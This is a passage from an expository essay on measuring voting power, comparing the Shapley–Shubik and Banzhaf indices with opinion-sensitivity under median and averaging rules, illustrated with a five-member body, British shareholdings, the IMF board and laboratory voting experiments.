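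In the five-member body, if A drops out, the other four must all agree, and each has 1/4. If B drops out, A needs any one of C, D and E, which gives A 3/4 and each of them 1/12. The same holds if C, D or E drops out instead. A's average is therefore (0 + 4 × 3/4)/5 = 3/5, and B's is (1/4 + 0 + 3 × 1/12)/5 = 1/10.

The Banzhaf index does not have this property. A's average would be 4/5 × 7/8 = 0.7, not 7/8. Haimanko considers the property a reasonable requirement for a measure of influence, but the Banzhaf index is the probability that a voter changes the result, and it is hard to see why that probability should equal this average. When a member drops out and the quota stays the same, proposals become harder to pass, and a voter's influence can rise or fall.

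The average over *p* is a better reason to doubt that the Shapley–Shubik index measures only a share of a prize, because it involves only yes/no votes by people whose common leaning is unknown, with no bargaining, prize or binding agreement. Felsenthal and Machover are right that the two indices answer different questions, but one difference between them is the assumption about how votes are likely to fall, which is a question about influence.

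### One large member and many tiny ones

The indices differ most when one member holds a large block of votes and everyone else holds very few. In *Values of Large Games II*, John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley call the tiny voters an "ocean" because they have no order or cohesion.

Suppose one member, L, holds a third of the votes, the ocean holds the rest, and a simple majority decides. L has a swing if the ocean's yes votes make up between 1/6 and 1/2 of all votes. Below 1/6, the proposal fails even with L's votes, and above 1/2, it passes without them.

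In a random order, L is equally likely to arrive at any point in the ocean, so the votes that come before L are equally likely to make up any share between 0 and 2/3 of the total. L completes the majority when that share is between 1/6 and 1/2, which is half of the range, so L's Shapley–Shubik index tends to 1/2. For a member with a share *w* < 1/2 of the votes, the same reasoning gives *w*/(1 − *w*).

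If the tiny voters flip coins, almost exactly half of the ocean votes yes. Those votes are 1/3 of the total, the middle of the range in which L is decisive, so L's Banzhaf index tends to 1. The convergence is fast. If L has 50 votes and 100 others have one vote each, L's Shapley–Shubik index is 50/101, but when the others flip coins, L is not decisive only about 4 times in 10 million.

The gap comes from different assumptions about how the tiny voters divide. L decides the result unless more than three quarters of them vote the same way. That happens half of the time under random orders and almost never when each tiny voter flips a coin. If the yes share among them varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, L decides about 99% of votes. With a standard deviation of 25 points, L decides about 68%. The Banzhaf value is closer to L's actual chance of deciding a vote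 unless the tiny voters often move together in landslides.

If there are two large members instead of one, each with a third of the votes, the index gives each of them 1/4 of the power and gives the ocean, which has the remaining third of the votes, 1/2. Shapley and Shubik had already noted in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* that small holders have more power per share than two equally large ones.

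### Shareholders and the International Monetary Fund

To test the indices against evidence about who controls companies, Leech collected the shareholdings above 0.25% in 444 large British companies in 1985 and 1986. He based his standard on case studies of American corporations in the 1920s, which put the threshold for control at about 20% of the votes, and on the London Stock Exchange's rule that 30% is a controlling holding. A good index should therefore be close to 1 almost always for a holder with more than 30%, and often for one with 20% to 30%.

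The smaller shareholdings were unknown, so he calculated each index twice, once with the remaining shares in blocks of 0.25% and once with them spread over infinitely many holders. The ranges below come from these two calculations.

| Company | Largest holding | Second largest | Shapley–Shubik, largest holder | Normalised Banzhaf, largest holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 0.28 | 0.98–1.00 |
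| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 0.25 | 0.20–0.23 |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 0.45 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 0.36 | 0.37–0.55 |

The largest shareholders in Sun Life and Liberty have almost the same stake, but Liberty has a second shareholder with an equal stake. Only the Banzhaf index shows a large difference in power between the largest shareholders of the two companies. Leech concludes that the Shapley–Shubik index seriously understates the power of a dominant shareholder.

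His test concerns influence, since he assumes that shareholders cannot take private benefits from controlling the company, so it doesn't show that the index fails as a measure of shares in a prize. He judges the indices against expert opinion about control, not a record of who decided which votes. He notes that company meetings are often poorly attended, and low attendance gives a 30% holder more control than either index measures.

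Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, applies Leech's finding to the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where 191 countries hold votes mainly in proportion to their financial contributions. The United States has 16.49% of the votes, Japan has 6.14%, and many countries have less than 0.1%. She argues that the Shapley–Shubik index would underestimate the largest member's influence because the IMF has a few large members and many small ones, and she uses only the Banzhaf index. Its normalised value for the United States is 23.26% when half of the votes are enough to pass a decision, and 16.93%, close to its share of the votes, when the threshold is 58%.

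She illustrates the problem with a member who has 20% of the votes. With 50 equal small voters holding the rest, that member's normalised Banzhaf index is 48%. With 200, it is 98%, while the member's Shapley–Shubik index stays near 25%.

The IMF is far from this extreme. If the other 190 members were all tiny, *w*/(1 − *w*) would give the United States a Shapley–Shubik value of about 20%, and its normalised Banzhaf index would be close to 100% instead of 23%. But Japan and China hold about 6% each and Germany about 5%, so the combined vote of the other members can vary widely even if each flips a coin. The normalised figure also does not show how large the American advantage is. The published weights imply that the United States would have a swing in roughly three votes out of four if every member voted by coin flip. The argument that the Shapley–Shubik index understates American influence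 therefore rests on the comparison with companies, and Petróczy offers no separate evidence about who prevails at the IMF.

### Equal values and equal roles

A rule that gives all voters the same index value does not necessarily treat them alike. Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, call a rule fair under an index if every voter has the same value. They examine when fair rules exist among those that choose between two candidates, never end in a tie, treat both candidates alike and never hurt a candidate who gains a vote.

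Majority rule is fair whenever the number of voters is odd. With an even number, it can end in a tie, and letting a chairperson break the tie gives that voter more power. With six voters, a rule can instead let any four win and settle 3–3 splits with a list of ten winning groups of three. The list contains one side of every possible split, and each voter is in five of the ten groups.

Fair rules under the Shapley–Shubik index exist for every number of voters except the powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on). Under the Banzhaf index, the only exceptions are 2, 4 and 8. With 16 voters, a rule can therefore give everyone the same Banzhaf index, but it must then give them unequal Shapley–Shubik values.

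Under rules of this kind, the Banzhaf index depends only on how many winning coalitions include the voter. It is that number divided by 2ⁿ⁻², minus 1. In the five-member body, A belongs to 15 winning coalitions and B to 9, so their indices are 15/8 − 1 = 7/8 and 9/8 − 1 = 1/8.

The Shapley–Shubik index also depends on the coalitions' sizes. For each size, some fraction of the coalitions that include the voter win. The index is 2/*n* times the sum of these fractions, minus 1. For A the fractions are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the index is 8/5 − 1 = 3/5.

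With four voters, a fair rule would give everyone 1/4, so the fractions would have to add up to 5/2. But each voter belongs to 1, 3, 3 and 1 sets of sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the sum is always a whole number of thirds, which 5/2 is not. Whenever the number of voters is a power of two, these counts are all odd, and the same contradiction arises.

Two voters can score equally on each index and still have different roles. Voters can also all have the same role under a rule that lets a minority win. In one example, nine voters form three groups of three, and a candidate wins by taking a majority in at least two groups. Four voters can then beat five if two are in one group and two are in another.

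In another example with nine voters, five votes normally win, but nine particular groups of four can win against the other five. Each voter is in four of these groups, so if all voters have the same probability of voting yes, they all have the same chance of a swing, whatever that probability is. Each index is therefore the same for all nine. But voter 1 shares three of their four groups with voter 4, while voter 2 shares at most two with any other voter, so no relabelling that leaves the rule unchanged can put voter 1 in voter 2's place. This difference has no effect as long as the model treats all voters' leanings alike, but it can matter once some pairs agree more often than others.

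## Opinion-sensitivity: how far the outcome moves when one opinion moves

The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices count swings, which are all or nothing. When a body picks a point on a scale, one voter can also move the result partway along the scale, and opinion-sensitivity measures how far.

Suppose *n* voters hold the opinions *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, and some rule turns these into an outcome *y*. The opinion-sensitivity of voter *i* is the derivative

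∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ,

which describes the effect of a very small change of opinion, with the others fixed. Huang, Siegenfeld and Gelman (2022), in *How Democracies Polarize*, define representation by this formula and describe it as a causal effect. A value of 1 means that the outcome moves exactly as far as the opinion, and a value of 0 means that it does not move at all.

If the five-member body uses the weighted average, a rise of 0.7 in A's opinion raises the outcome by 0.3, so A's sensitivity is 3/7. The same rise in any other member's opinion raises the outcome by 0.1, so B, C, D and E each have a sensitivity of 1/7. Each member's sensitivity equals their share of the votes, whatever the members' opinions are. Under the weighted median, the outcome is B's opinion of 4 million, so B has a sensitivity of 1 and everyone else has 0.

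For a larger change of opinion, we can divide the change in the outcome by the change in the opinion. If B's opinion rises from 4 to 8, the weighted median rises with it to 6, which is C's opinion, and stops there. The outcome moves by 2 million when the opinion moves by 4 million, so the ratio is 1/2. Huang and colleagues note that some cases require a finite change like this, because the outcome can jump, and it has no derivative where it jumps.

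### From one set of opinions to many

Napel and Widgrén measure power in two steps. First, they take one set of opinions and compare the actual outcome with what they call the "shadow outcome", which would have resulted if the voter had wanted something slightly different. The difference between the two outcomes, divided by the change in the voter's opinion, is the voter's *ex post* power. Then they average this value over all possible sets of opinions, weighted by probability, to get the voter's *ex ante* power.

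An example with three voters and simple majority rule, where the outcome is the middle opinion, illustrates ex post power. Suppose two voters want 4 million and 7 million. As the third voter's opinion rises from 0 to 10 million, the outcome stays at 4 million until the opinion reaches that amount, follows it up to 7 million, and then stays there. The outcome's sensitivity to the third voter's opinion is 1 when that opinion is between 4 and 7 million, and 0 otherwise.

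The weighted median of the five-member body follows the same pattern. The table shows which outcomes each member could bring about by changing their opinion while the others keep theirs.

| Member | Opinion (millions) | Outcomes within reach | Sensitivity now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 to 9 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 to 6 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 to 4 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 3 to 4 | 0 |
| E | 9 | 3 to 4 | 0 |

A could move the outcome farther than anyone else, yet A's sensitivity is 0, because A's opinion of 3 lies outside A's range and a small change leaves it outside. Ex post power measures only how the outcome responds to small changes from the present opinions. Napel and Widgrén mention alternatives that take larger changes into account, such as the width of the range or the smallest change in opinion that would affect the outcome. To affect the outcome, A needs to move by just over 1 million and E by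 more than 5 million. Averaging sensitivity over many sets of opinions also shows A's advantage, since A's opinion will often fall inside such a wide range.

### An agenda setter and five voters

The two-step method can also measure power that does not come from votes. In Napel and Widgrén's main example, an agenda setter makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal to five voters, and it needs four votes to pass. Outcomes lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and if the proposal fails, the outcome is the status quo, 0.

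A voter with opinion *x* accepts any proposal up to 2*x*, because 2*x* is as far above *x* as the status quo is below it. The proposal needs four votes, so it passes if the voter with the second-lowest opinion accepts it. Call that opinion *m* and the setter's own opinion *s*. The setter proposes *s* if it is no higher than 2*m*, and otherwise proposes 2*m*, the most that will pass:

outcome = the smaller of *s* and 2*m*.

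Suppose the voters' opinions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so the limit is 0.6. A setter who wants 0.5 gets it and has a sensitivity of 1. A setter who wants 0.8 gets only 0.6. In the second case, the voter at 0.3 has a sensitivity of 2, because a rise of 0.01 in this voter's opinion raises the limit by 0.02. The setter and the other four voters have a sensitivity of 0.

To find ex ante power, Napel and Widgrén assume that all six opinions are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The setter gets the outcome *s* whenever *m* is above *s*/2. The chance that *m* is above *t* is the chance that at most one of the five voters is below *t*, which is (1 − *t*)⁵ + 5*t*(1 − *t*)⁴. Averaging this over *t* = *s*/2, which ranges from 0 to 1/2, gives a 0.625 chance that the setter gets *s*. In the remaining 0.375 of cases, the second-lowest voter's opinion limits the outcome,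 and each of the five voters is equally likely to be second-lowest.

| | Chance that a small change of opinion moves the outcome | Sensitivity when it does | Ex ante power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Each voter | 0.075 | 2 | 0.15 |
| The five voters together | 0.375 | 2 | 0.75 |

Napel and Widgrén conclude that the agenda setter has more than four times the power of a single voter, and that the five voters together have slightly more power than the setter. The second conclusion depends on measuring how far the outcome moves. The setter's opinion determines the outcome far more often than a voter's does, but when a voter's opinion does matter, it moves the outcome twice as far as the setter's would. The Banzhaf index gives each of the five voters 1/4 under a four-out-of-five rule, whether or not someone else controls the agenda.

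### The whole electorate as a distribution

A list of individual opinions is awkward for a country with millions of voters, so Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe the electorate by a curve *f*(*x*). The area under the curve between two points is the number of citizens whose opinions lie between them. They define an election as any process that assigns each such curve an outcome *y*, the opinion of the winner.

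This process includes how candidates come forward. Any single election is a choice between a few people, but if the electorate had held different opinions, other candidates might have run or the same ones might have taken other positions. Huang and colleagues explain that the outcome can therefore vary continuously with the electorate's opinions.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam define the representation of an opinion *x* as the change in the outcome when one citizen moves from *x* to *x* + *c*, divided by *c*, as *c* shrinks towards zero. Moving a citizen has the same effect as removing one at *x* and adding one at *x* + *c*. So if *I*(*x*) is the effect on the outcome of adding one citizen at *x*, the representation of *x* is the slope of *I* at *x*.

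When the outcome is the average of *N* opinions, adding a citizen at *x* moves it by about (*x* − *y*)/*N*. This effect rises by 1/*N* for each unit of *x*, so every opinion has a representation of 1/*N*. When the outcome is the median, any extra citizen above it moves it up by the same tiny amount, however extreme their opinion. The slope of *I* is zero everywhere except at the median, where *I* jumps.

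The curve does not show who holds which opinion, so it suits elections in which every vote counts equally. The five-member body has unequal votes, so we need the formula for individual voters.

### Why the values add up to 1

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam place one restriction on elections, which they call *translational invariance*. If every opinion shifts by *c*, the outcome must also shift by *c*. They prove that the sensitivities of all voters then add up to 1, provided that the outcome varies smoothly with the opinions.

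For a finite body, the proof takes three steps.

1. Raise every opinion by the same very small amount *c*, one voter at a time.
2. Each voter's change moves the outcome by that voter's sensitivity times *c*, so the total movement is the sum of the sensitivities times *c*.
3. By translational invariance, the total movement is *c*. The sum of the sensitivities is therefore 1.

For an electorate described by a curve, the sum becomes an integral, ∫*f*(*x*)*r*(*x*)d*x* = 1, where *r*(*x*) is the representation of the opinion *x*.

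The values in the five-member body add up to 1 under both rules, as this result requires, since 3/7 + 4 × 1/7 = 1 and 1 + 0 = 1. The Shapley–Shubik values also add up to 1, but that total is an axiom, while the total here follows from a property of the decision rule that anyone can check. Because the total is 1, the average sensitivity among a million voters is one in a million under every rule that meets the conditions. These rules differ only in how they distribute the total, and some voters' values can be negative.

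If the outcome doesn't vary smoothly with opinions, the voters' sensitivities may not add up to the effect of everyone moving together. Suppose three voters all want 4 million and the median decides. If one of them changes their mind, the median stays at 4 million, so each voter has a sensitivity of 0 and the sum is 0. But if all three change their minds together, the outcome moves with them.

Translational invariance can fail too. In the agenda-setter example, the ex ante values add up to 0.625 + 0.75 = 1.375 instead of 1. If the outcome is at the setter's limit, 2*m*, and all six opinions rise by *c*, the outcome rises by 2*c* because the status quo stays at 0. If the status quo *q* also rose by *c*, the limit, which in general is 2*m* − *q*, would rise by *c*.

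### Between the median and the average

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also consider a rule between the median, which minimizes total distance, and the average, which minimizes total squared distance. It minimizes the total of

√(*a*²*d*² + *b*²),

where *d* is the distance between an opinion and the outcome, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. This penalty behaves like a squared distance when *d* is small and like a plain distance when *d* is large. A large *b* brings the outcome close to the average, and a small *b* brings it close to the median. In their model of two competing candidates, the penalty describes how strongly citizens prefer the nearer candidate. Under the intermediate rule, this preference grows with the citizen's distance from both candidates and then levels off.

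We can think of the slope of each voter's penalty as a pull on the outcome, which settles where the pulls cancel. If a voter's opinion changes, the outcome moves only if the strength of the pull changes, and that depends on how curved the penalty is at that distance. A voter's sensitivity is therefore proportional to the curvature. A squared distance has the same curvature everywhere, so the average gives equal values. A plain distance is straight everywhere except at zero, so the median gives everything to the voter whose opinion is the outcome. For the intermediate rule, sensitivity is proportional to

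(1 + *a*²*d*²/*b*²)^(−3/2),

which is highest at the outcome and falls off smoothly on both sides.

The table applies the three rules to the five-member body, counting each penalty once per vote. For the intermediate rule, *a* and *b* are both 1 and distances are in millions.

| Member | Votes | Opinion | Weighted median | Intermediate rule | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.376 | 0.429 |
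| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.504 | 0.143 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.143 |
| D | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.143 |
| E | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.143 |
| Outcome | | | 4 | 4.37 | 5 |

Under the intermediate rule, B has more influence than A, even though it has only a third as many votes, because B is much closer to the outcome. E has almost no influence. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam think that in real elections citizens far from both candidates may not vote, and that their sensitivity can then be negative.

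Sensitivity also spreads out if voters take each other's wishes into account. Huang and colleagues model this by letting each citizen vote according to a weighted average of their own opinion and those of the people they know. Suppose three voters want 2, 5 and 9 million, and each gives their own opinion a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/4. They then vote as if they wanted 4.5, 5.25 and 6.25 million, and the median is 5.25 million. The middle voter's sensitivity falls from 1 to 1/2 and each of the others' rises from 0 to 1/4, so the total is still 1.

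### The choice of scale

Opinion-sensitivity compares how far the outcome moves with how far one opinion moves, so distances on the scale must be meaningful. Napel and Widgrén make this assumption explicitly and leave purely ordered scales to later work. Changing the unit from millions to thousands doesn't affect the sensitivity, because it multiplies both distances by the same number, but stretching some parts of the scale more than others does.

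Suppose two voters want to spend 1 million and 4 million on a square park, each million buys one hectare, and the outcome is the average, 2.5 million. Each voter has a sensitivity of 1/2 when opinions are measured in money. We could equally well describe the opinions by the length of the park's side, as 100 metres and 200 metres, with an outcome of 158 metres. The outcome would then rise by 0.32 metres if the first voter wanted one more metre, and by 0.63 metres if the second voter did. The voters no longer have equal influence, and their sensitivities no longer add up to 1.

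Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam reply that translational invariance is always relative to a *metric*, a way of measuring distances between opinions. The values add up to 1 as long as the election is translationally invariant under some metric and representation uses that same metric. In the park example, the election is translationally invariant when opinions are measured in money, but not when they are measured by the length of the side.

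This reply saves the theorem, but it does not always single out one metric. If both voters raise their amounts by 1%, the average also rises by 1%, so averaging is also translationally invariant on a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage changes count as equal distances. On that scale, the voter who wants 1 million has a sensitivity of 1/5 and the voter who wants 4 million has 4/5, and these again add up to 1. Choosing between equal influence and a four-to-one ratio requires a reason from outside the theory.

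Money is an obvious unit of distance when the opinions are about a budget. A left–right spectrum has no natural unit, so comparisons between moderate and extreme voters are less reliable. The median rule avoids this problem because its outcome is the median voter's own opinion. The two move together, so the median voter's sensitivity is 1 and every other voter's is 0 under any metric.

### Exaggerated reports

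The equal values under averaging also depend on voters reporting their opinions honestly. If the five-member body averages its members' reports, E can raise the outcome from 5 to 5.14 million, closer to what E wants, by reporting 10 instead of 9. A can lower it to 3.71 million by reporting 0 instead of 3. The Victorian statistician Francis Galton recommended the median for this kind of reason, writing that the average gives "a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of his biography).

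Some tax systems average taxpayers' choices. French companies, for example, must pay a training tax but can choose which institutions receive it, so the division of the money is an average of their choices, weighted by what they pay. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, worked out what happens under an averaging rule when everyone exaggerates. They assume that voters know each other's opinions and weights, and that reports must lie within fixed limits. Everyone who wants more than the outcome then reports the highest permitted value, and everyone who wants less reports the lowest. Only a voter whose opinion equals the outcome may report something in between.

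If reports in the five-member body can range from 0 to 10 million, C, D and E report 10 million, while A and B report 0. The outcome is 30/7, or 4.29 million. No member can get a better outcome by changing their report, because each has already gone as far as possible in the direction they want. A small change in any member's opinion doesn't change any report, so all five have a sensitivity of 0 instead of 3/7 and 1/7. The sensitivities add up to 0 because the fixed ends of the scale break translational invariance.

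If B wanted 5 million instead of 4 million, B could bring the outcome to 5 million by reporting 5 million, given the other members' extreme reports. B's sensitivity would then be 1. Renault and Trannoy prove that the equilibrium outcome is always the median of the voters' opinions combined with a set of points calculated from the weights. So under strategic averaging, a small change in one voter's opinion moves the outcome either by the same amount or not at all.

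People in a laboratory behaved much as this theory predicts. In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) had 135 students choose numbers from 1 to 100 in groups of five. Depending on the group, the outcome was the average of the five numbers, the average after dropping the highest and lowest, or the median. Each student had a personal target and earned more the closer the outcome came to it.

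Under both kinds of average, most votes were at the ends of the scale. With the plain average, the outcome differed from the strategic prediction by a mean of 4.6 points and from the result of honest voting by a mean of 8.5 points. Conditions favored strategic voting because the students knew each other's targets and could watch the votes change in real time. Voters with less information may exaggerate less precisely, but anyone who expects the outcome to be too low has a reason to report a higher number.

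Dropping extreme votes, as some sports do with judges' marks, did not solve the problem. If five people report honestly, this rule gives the three middle voters a sensitivity of 1/3 each and the outer two 0. In one example from Louis and colleagues, the targets are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Honest reports would give an outcome of 0.35. Strategic voters instead submit three reports of 0 and two of 1, so the average of the middle three is 0.33. No voter has that target, and a small change in anyone's target would not alter the outcome.

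The objection applies to bodies that average the opinions their members report. In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's model of two competing candidates, citizens don't report a number they could exaggerate. More generally, their *y* is the outcome that results from citizens' true opinions, so it already includes the effect of any strategic voting. The value 1/*n* is correct if the outcome equals the average of those true opinions, which a written constitutional rule does not guarantee.

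### Rules that leave no reason to exaggerate

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever get a result they like better by misreporting their opinion. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules in which voters report only their favourite point, and identified all the strategy-proof ones for single-peaked preferences on a line. If such a rule also treats all voters alike and never chooses a point that everyone likes less than some other point, it chooses the median of the *n* voters' reports and *n* − 1 fixed ballots, which later authors call "phantom voters". With an odd number of voters, placing half the phantoms at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median.

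Strategy-proof rules give each voter a sensitivity of either 0 or 1. Suppose the outcome is below your opinion, and a small rise in your opinion would raise the outcome. You could then report a slightly higher opinion than you hold and get a result closer to your real one, so the rule would not be strategy-proof. The same argument applies if the outcome is above your opinion. A strategy-proof rule must therefore give a sensitivity of 0 to every voter whose opinion differs from the outcome.

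Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves a more general version that also covers unequal voters, provided that the possible outcomes form an unbroken interval. If everyone else's report is fixed, one voter can bring about any outcome between a lower and an upper limit. The rule must select the point in this interval that the voter likes best, since otherwise the voter would misreport to get it. The outcome is therefore the voter's opinion if it lies between the limits, and the nearer limit if it doesn't. Its sensitivity to the opinion is 1 inside the limits and 0 outside them. The limits can differ widely between voters. In the five-member body, the weighted median gives A the range from 4 to 9 and E only the range from 3 to 4.

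Placing the fixed ballots, or phantoms, elsewhere on the scale can make a strategy-proof rule resemble an average. With five equal voters and a scale from 0 to 10, put four phantoms at 2, 4, 6 and 8. If three voters want 10 and two want 0, the median of all nine ballots is 6, which is also the average of the five opinions. The median of the five opinions alone is 10. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) shows that evenly spaced phantoms produce the greatest total welfare of any strategy-proof rule if opinions are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale and a voter's loss is the squared distance to the outcome. Renault and Trannoy's strategic voters reach the same outcomes when they have equal weights and the official rule is the average.

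In this example, the outcome of 6 is a phantom's ballot, so a small change in any real voter's opinion has no effect. When the outcome is a single voter's opinion, that voter has a sensitivity of 1 and the rest have 0. No strategy-proof rule can therefore give everyone the same positive sensitivity for a given set of opinions, as the average does with honest reports. A strategy-proof rule can treat voters equally only over many sets of opinions, by giving each the same chance of deciding the outcome.

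## Why the Shapley–Shubik index equals average opinion-sensitivity under the median rule

Under the weighted median, a voter's opinion-sensitivity for any set of opinions is either 1 or 0. Its average over many sets of opinions is therefore the probability that the voter's opinion is the outcome. If all opinions come independently from the same distribution, this probability is the voter's Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf index generally differs, because it covers only proposals that each voter is as likely to support as to oppose.

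### Sliding a cut-point along the scale

The five members of the body [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] want to spend 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 million on the park. For any amount *t*, we can ask whether the town should spend more than *t*. This is a yes/no question with its cut-point at *t*, and the members whose opinions lie above *t* say yes.

| Cut-point (millions) | Members who say yes | Yes votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
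| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 7 | yes |
| 3.5 | B, C, D, E | 4 | yes |
| 4.5 | C, D, E | 3 | no |
| 6.5 | D, E | 2 | no |

As the cut-point rises, members leave the yes side and never rejoin it, so the yes side wins at every cut-point below a certain point and loses at every cut-point above it. That point is the weighted median, which here is B's opinion, 4 million. On a scale that starts at 0, the outcome is therefore the length of the stretch on which the yes side wins.

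Now suppose that B's opinion rises from 4 million to 4.1 million. Only B's answers change, and only for cut-points between 4 and 4.1 million. At those cut-points C, D and E say yes and have 3 votes, so B's yes makes 4 and changes the result from no to yes. The outcome rises to 4.1 million. If E's opinion instead rises from 9 million to 9.1 million, E's answers change for cut-points between 9 and 9.1 million, but nobody else says yes at those cut-points, so E's single vote doesn't change the outcome.

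A voter's opinion-sensitivity under the weighted median is therefore 1 if the voter has a swing when the cut-point is at their own opinion, and 0 otherwise.

### Averaging over many sets of opinions

Suppose we don't know the members' opinions, but each one comes independently from the same continuous distribution. Let *p* be the probability that another member's opinion lies above voter *i*'s. At a cut-point placed at *i*'s opinion, each of the others then says yes with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that *i* has a swing is

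*h*ᵢ(*p*) = the sum of *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ over all sets of other voters that give *i* a swing,

where *s* is the number of voters in the set.

The value of *p* depends on where voter *i*'s opinion falls. If it is higher than 90% of the distribution, *p* is 0.1, and if it is higher than only 20%, *p* is 0.8. Since *i*'s opinion comes from the same distribution as the others, it is as likely to be in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth or any other. All values of *p* from 0 to 1 are therefore equally likely, and

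average opinion-sensitivity of voter *i* = ∫₀¹ *h*ᵢ(*p*) d*p*.

The integral of *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is *s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*!. This is the weight that the Shapley–Shubik index gives to a set of *s* voters, so the index equals average opinion-sensitivity under the median rule.

The average does not depend on whether opinions are spread evenly over the scale, cluster in the middle, form two opposing camps or follow any other distribution, because only the order of the opinions matters.

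The game theorist Guillermo Owen published the integral formula for the Shapley–Shubik index in 1972. He took the probability that a proposal passes when each voter has a separate probability of voting yes, and calculated how fast it rises as one voter's probability increases. That rate is the voter's chance of a swing. Napel and Widgrén credit Owen and the mathematician Philip Straffin with the probabilistic reading of the indices, and they model their own step from ex post to ex ante power on it.

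In *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, Kurz and colleagues derive the equality without an integral. If the members' votes are added up in order from the highest opinion to the lowest, the member who completes the majority is the pivotal voter, and this member's opinion is the weighted median. In the example, the order is E, D, C, B, A and the running total is 1, 2, 3, 4, so B is pivotal. If the opinions are independent and have the same distribution, all 120 orders of the five members are equally likely. The chance that a member's opinion is the outcome therefore equals the share of orders in which the member is pivotal, which is how Shapley and Shubik defined their index.

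### The yes-probability curve

For a given voter, *h*(*p*) is a curve that shows the chance of a swing for every probability of a yes. For A, it is the formula that we have already averaged to get 3/5:

1 − *p*⁴ − (1 − *p*)⁴.

B's two swings, with A alone and with C, D and E, give B the curve

*p*(1 − *p*)³ + *p*³(1 − *p*).

| Probability of a yes | A | B, C, D, E (each) | Sum of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
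| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.344 | 0.074 | 0.639 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.680 | 0.117 | 1.148 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.375 |
| Average over all values from 0 to 1 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 1 |

The Banzhaf index is the height of the curve at *p* = 1/2, and the Shapley–Shubik index is its average height. *p* = 1/2 corresponds to a cut-point with half of all likely opinions above it. The Shapley–Shubik index also includes lopsided proposals, on which every member is likely to vote the same way and A has a smaller advantage over the small members.

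The gap between the curve's height at *p* = 0.5 and its average height is much larger in a big electorate. With a million equal voters, the curve is 1 in 1,250 high at *p* = 0.5 and practically zero at *p* = 0.51, and the area under it, which equals its average height, is 1 in a million.

The 1 in 80,000 chance under the election forecast is this area times 12.6, the height of the forecast's distribution at 50%. The Shapley–Shubik index corresponds to a "forecast" in which every yes-probability is equally likely, so the distribution's height is 1 everywhere.

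### Straffin's two assumptions

Straffin (1977) described each index by an assumption about how likely the voters are to say yes. Petróczy and Csató (2026) explain both assumptions in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*. Under *independence*, each voter has a separate yes-probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Because these separate draws average 1/2, the votes behave like coin flips, and a voter's chance of a swing is the Banzhaf index. Under *homogeneity*, all voters share a single randomly drawn yes-probability, and a voter's chance of a swing is the Shapley–Shubik index. Petróczy and Csató interpret the shared probability as the proposal's "level of acceptability". When opinions lie on a line, a highly acceptable proposal has a cut-point below nearly everybody's opinion.

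Members' opinions are independent in the derivation above, but their votes tend to agree because all members face the same cut-point. If it is high, for example, all of them are likely to vote no. This is why the derivation gives the index that belongs to homogeneity rather than independence.

Suppose that two voters' opinions and the cut-point are three independent draws from the same distribution. Each of the three is equally likely to be in the middle, and the voters vote differently only if the cut-point is in the middle. They therefore vote the same way two thirds of the time, compared with half of the time if each flipped a coin.

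Petróczy and Csató use the Shapley–Shubik index for the EU Council because, in their opinion, support from some countries makes support from others more likely. In her study of the IMF, Petróczy argued for the Banzhaf index. Both arguments are about how members are likely to vote, and they can favor different indices for the same body.

Real votes need not fit either assumption. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, analysed 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals from LiquidFeedback, an online platform where members of Germany's Pirate Party could vote or delegate their vote. Members who voted regularly approved about 71% of proposals on average, and the share of yes votes per proposal was most often around three quarters. One likely reason for the high approval is that unpopular proposals failed to get the minimum number of supporters needed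 for a vote. If every member of the five-member body said yes with probability 0.71, A's chance of a swing would be 0.74 and B's 0.12. Kling and colleagues built new indices from the observed approval rates, and these predicted the power of voters with many delegated votes better than the standard indices did.

Their evidence counts against both indices as descriptions of actual yes/no votes, but it doesn't affect the Shapley–Shubik index as an average of opinion-sensitivity. When a body picks a point on a scale, nobody filters proposals beforehand, and the cut-point that matters for a voter is the voter's own opinion. If all opinions come from one distribution, it then follows mathematically that all values of *p* are equally likely.

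### Why one total is 1 and the other is not

When all opinions are distinct, exactly one member's opinion is the weighted median, so the members' sensitivities add up to 1. Their average sensitivities therefore also add up to 1.

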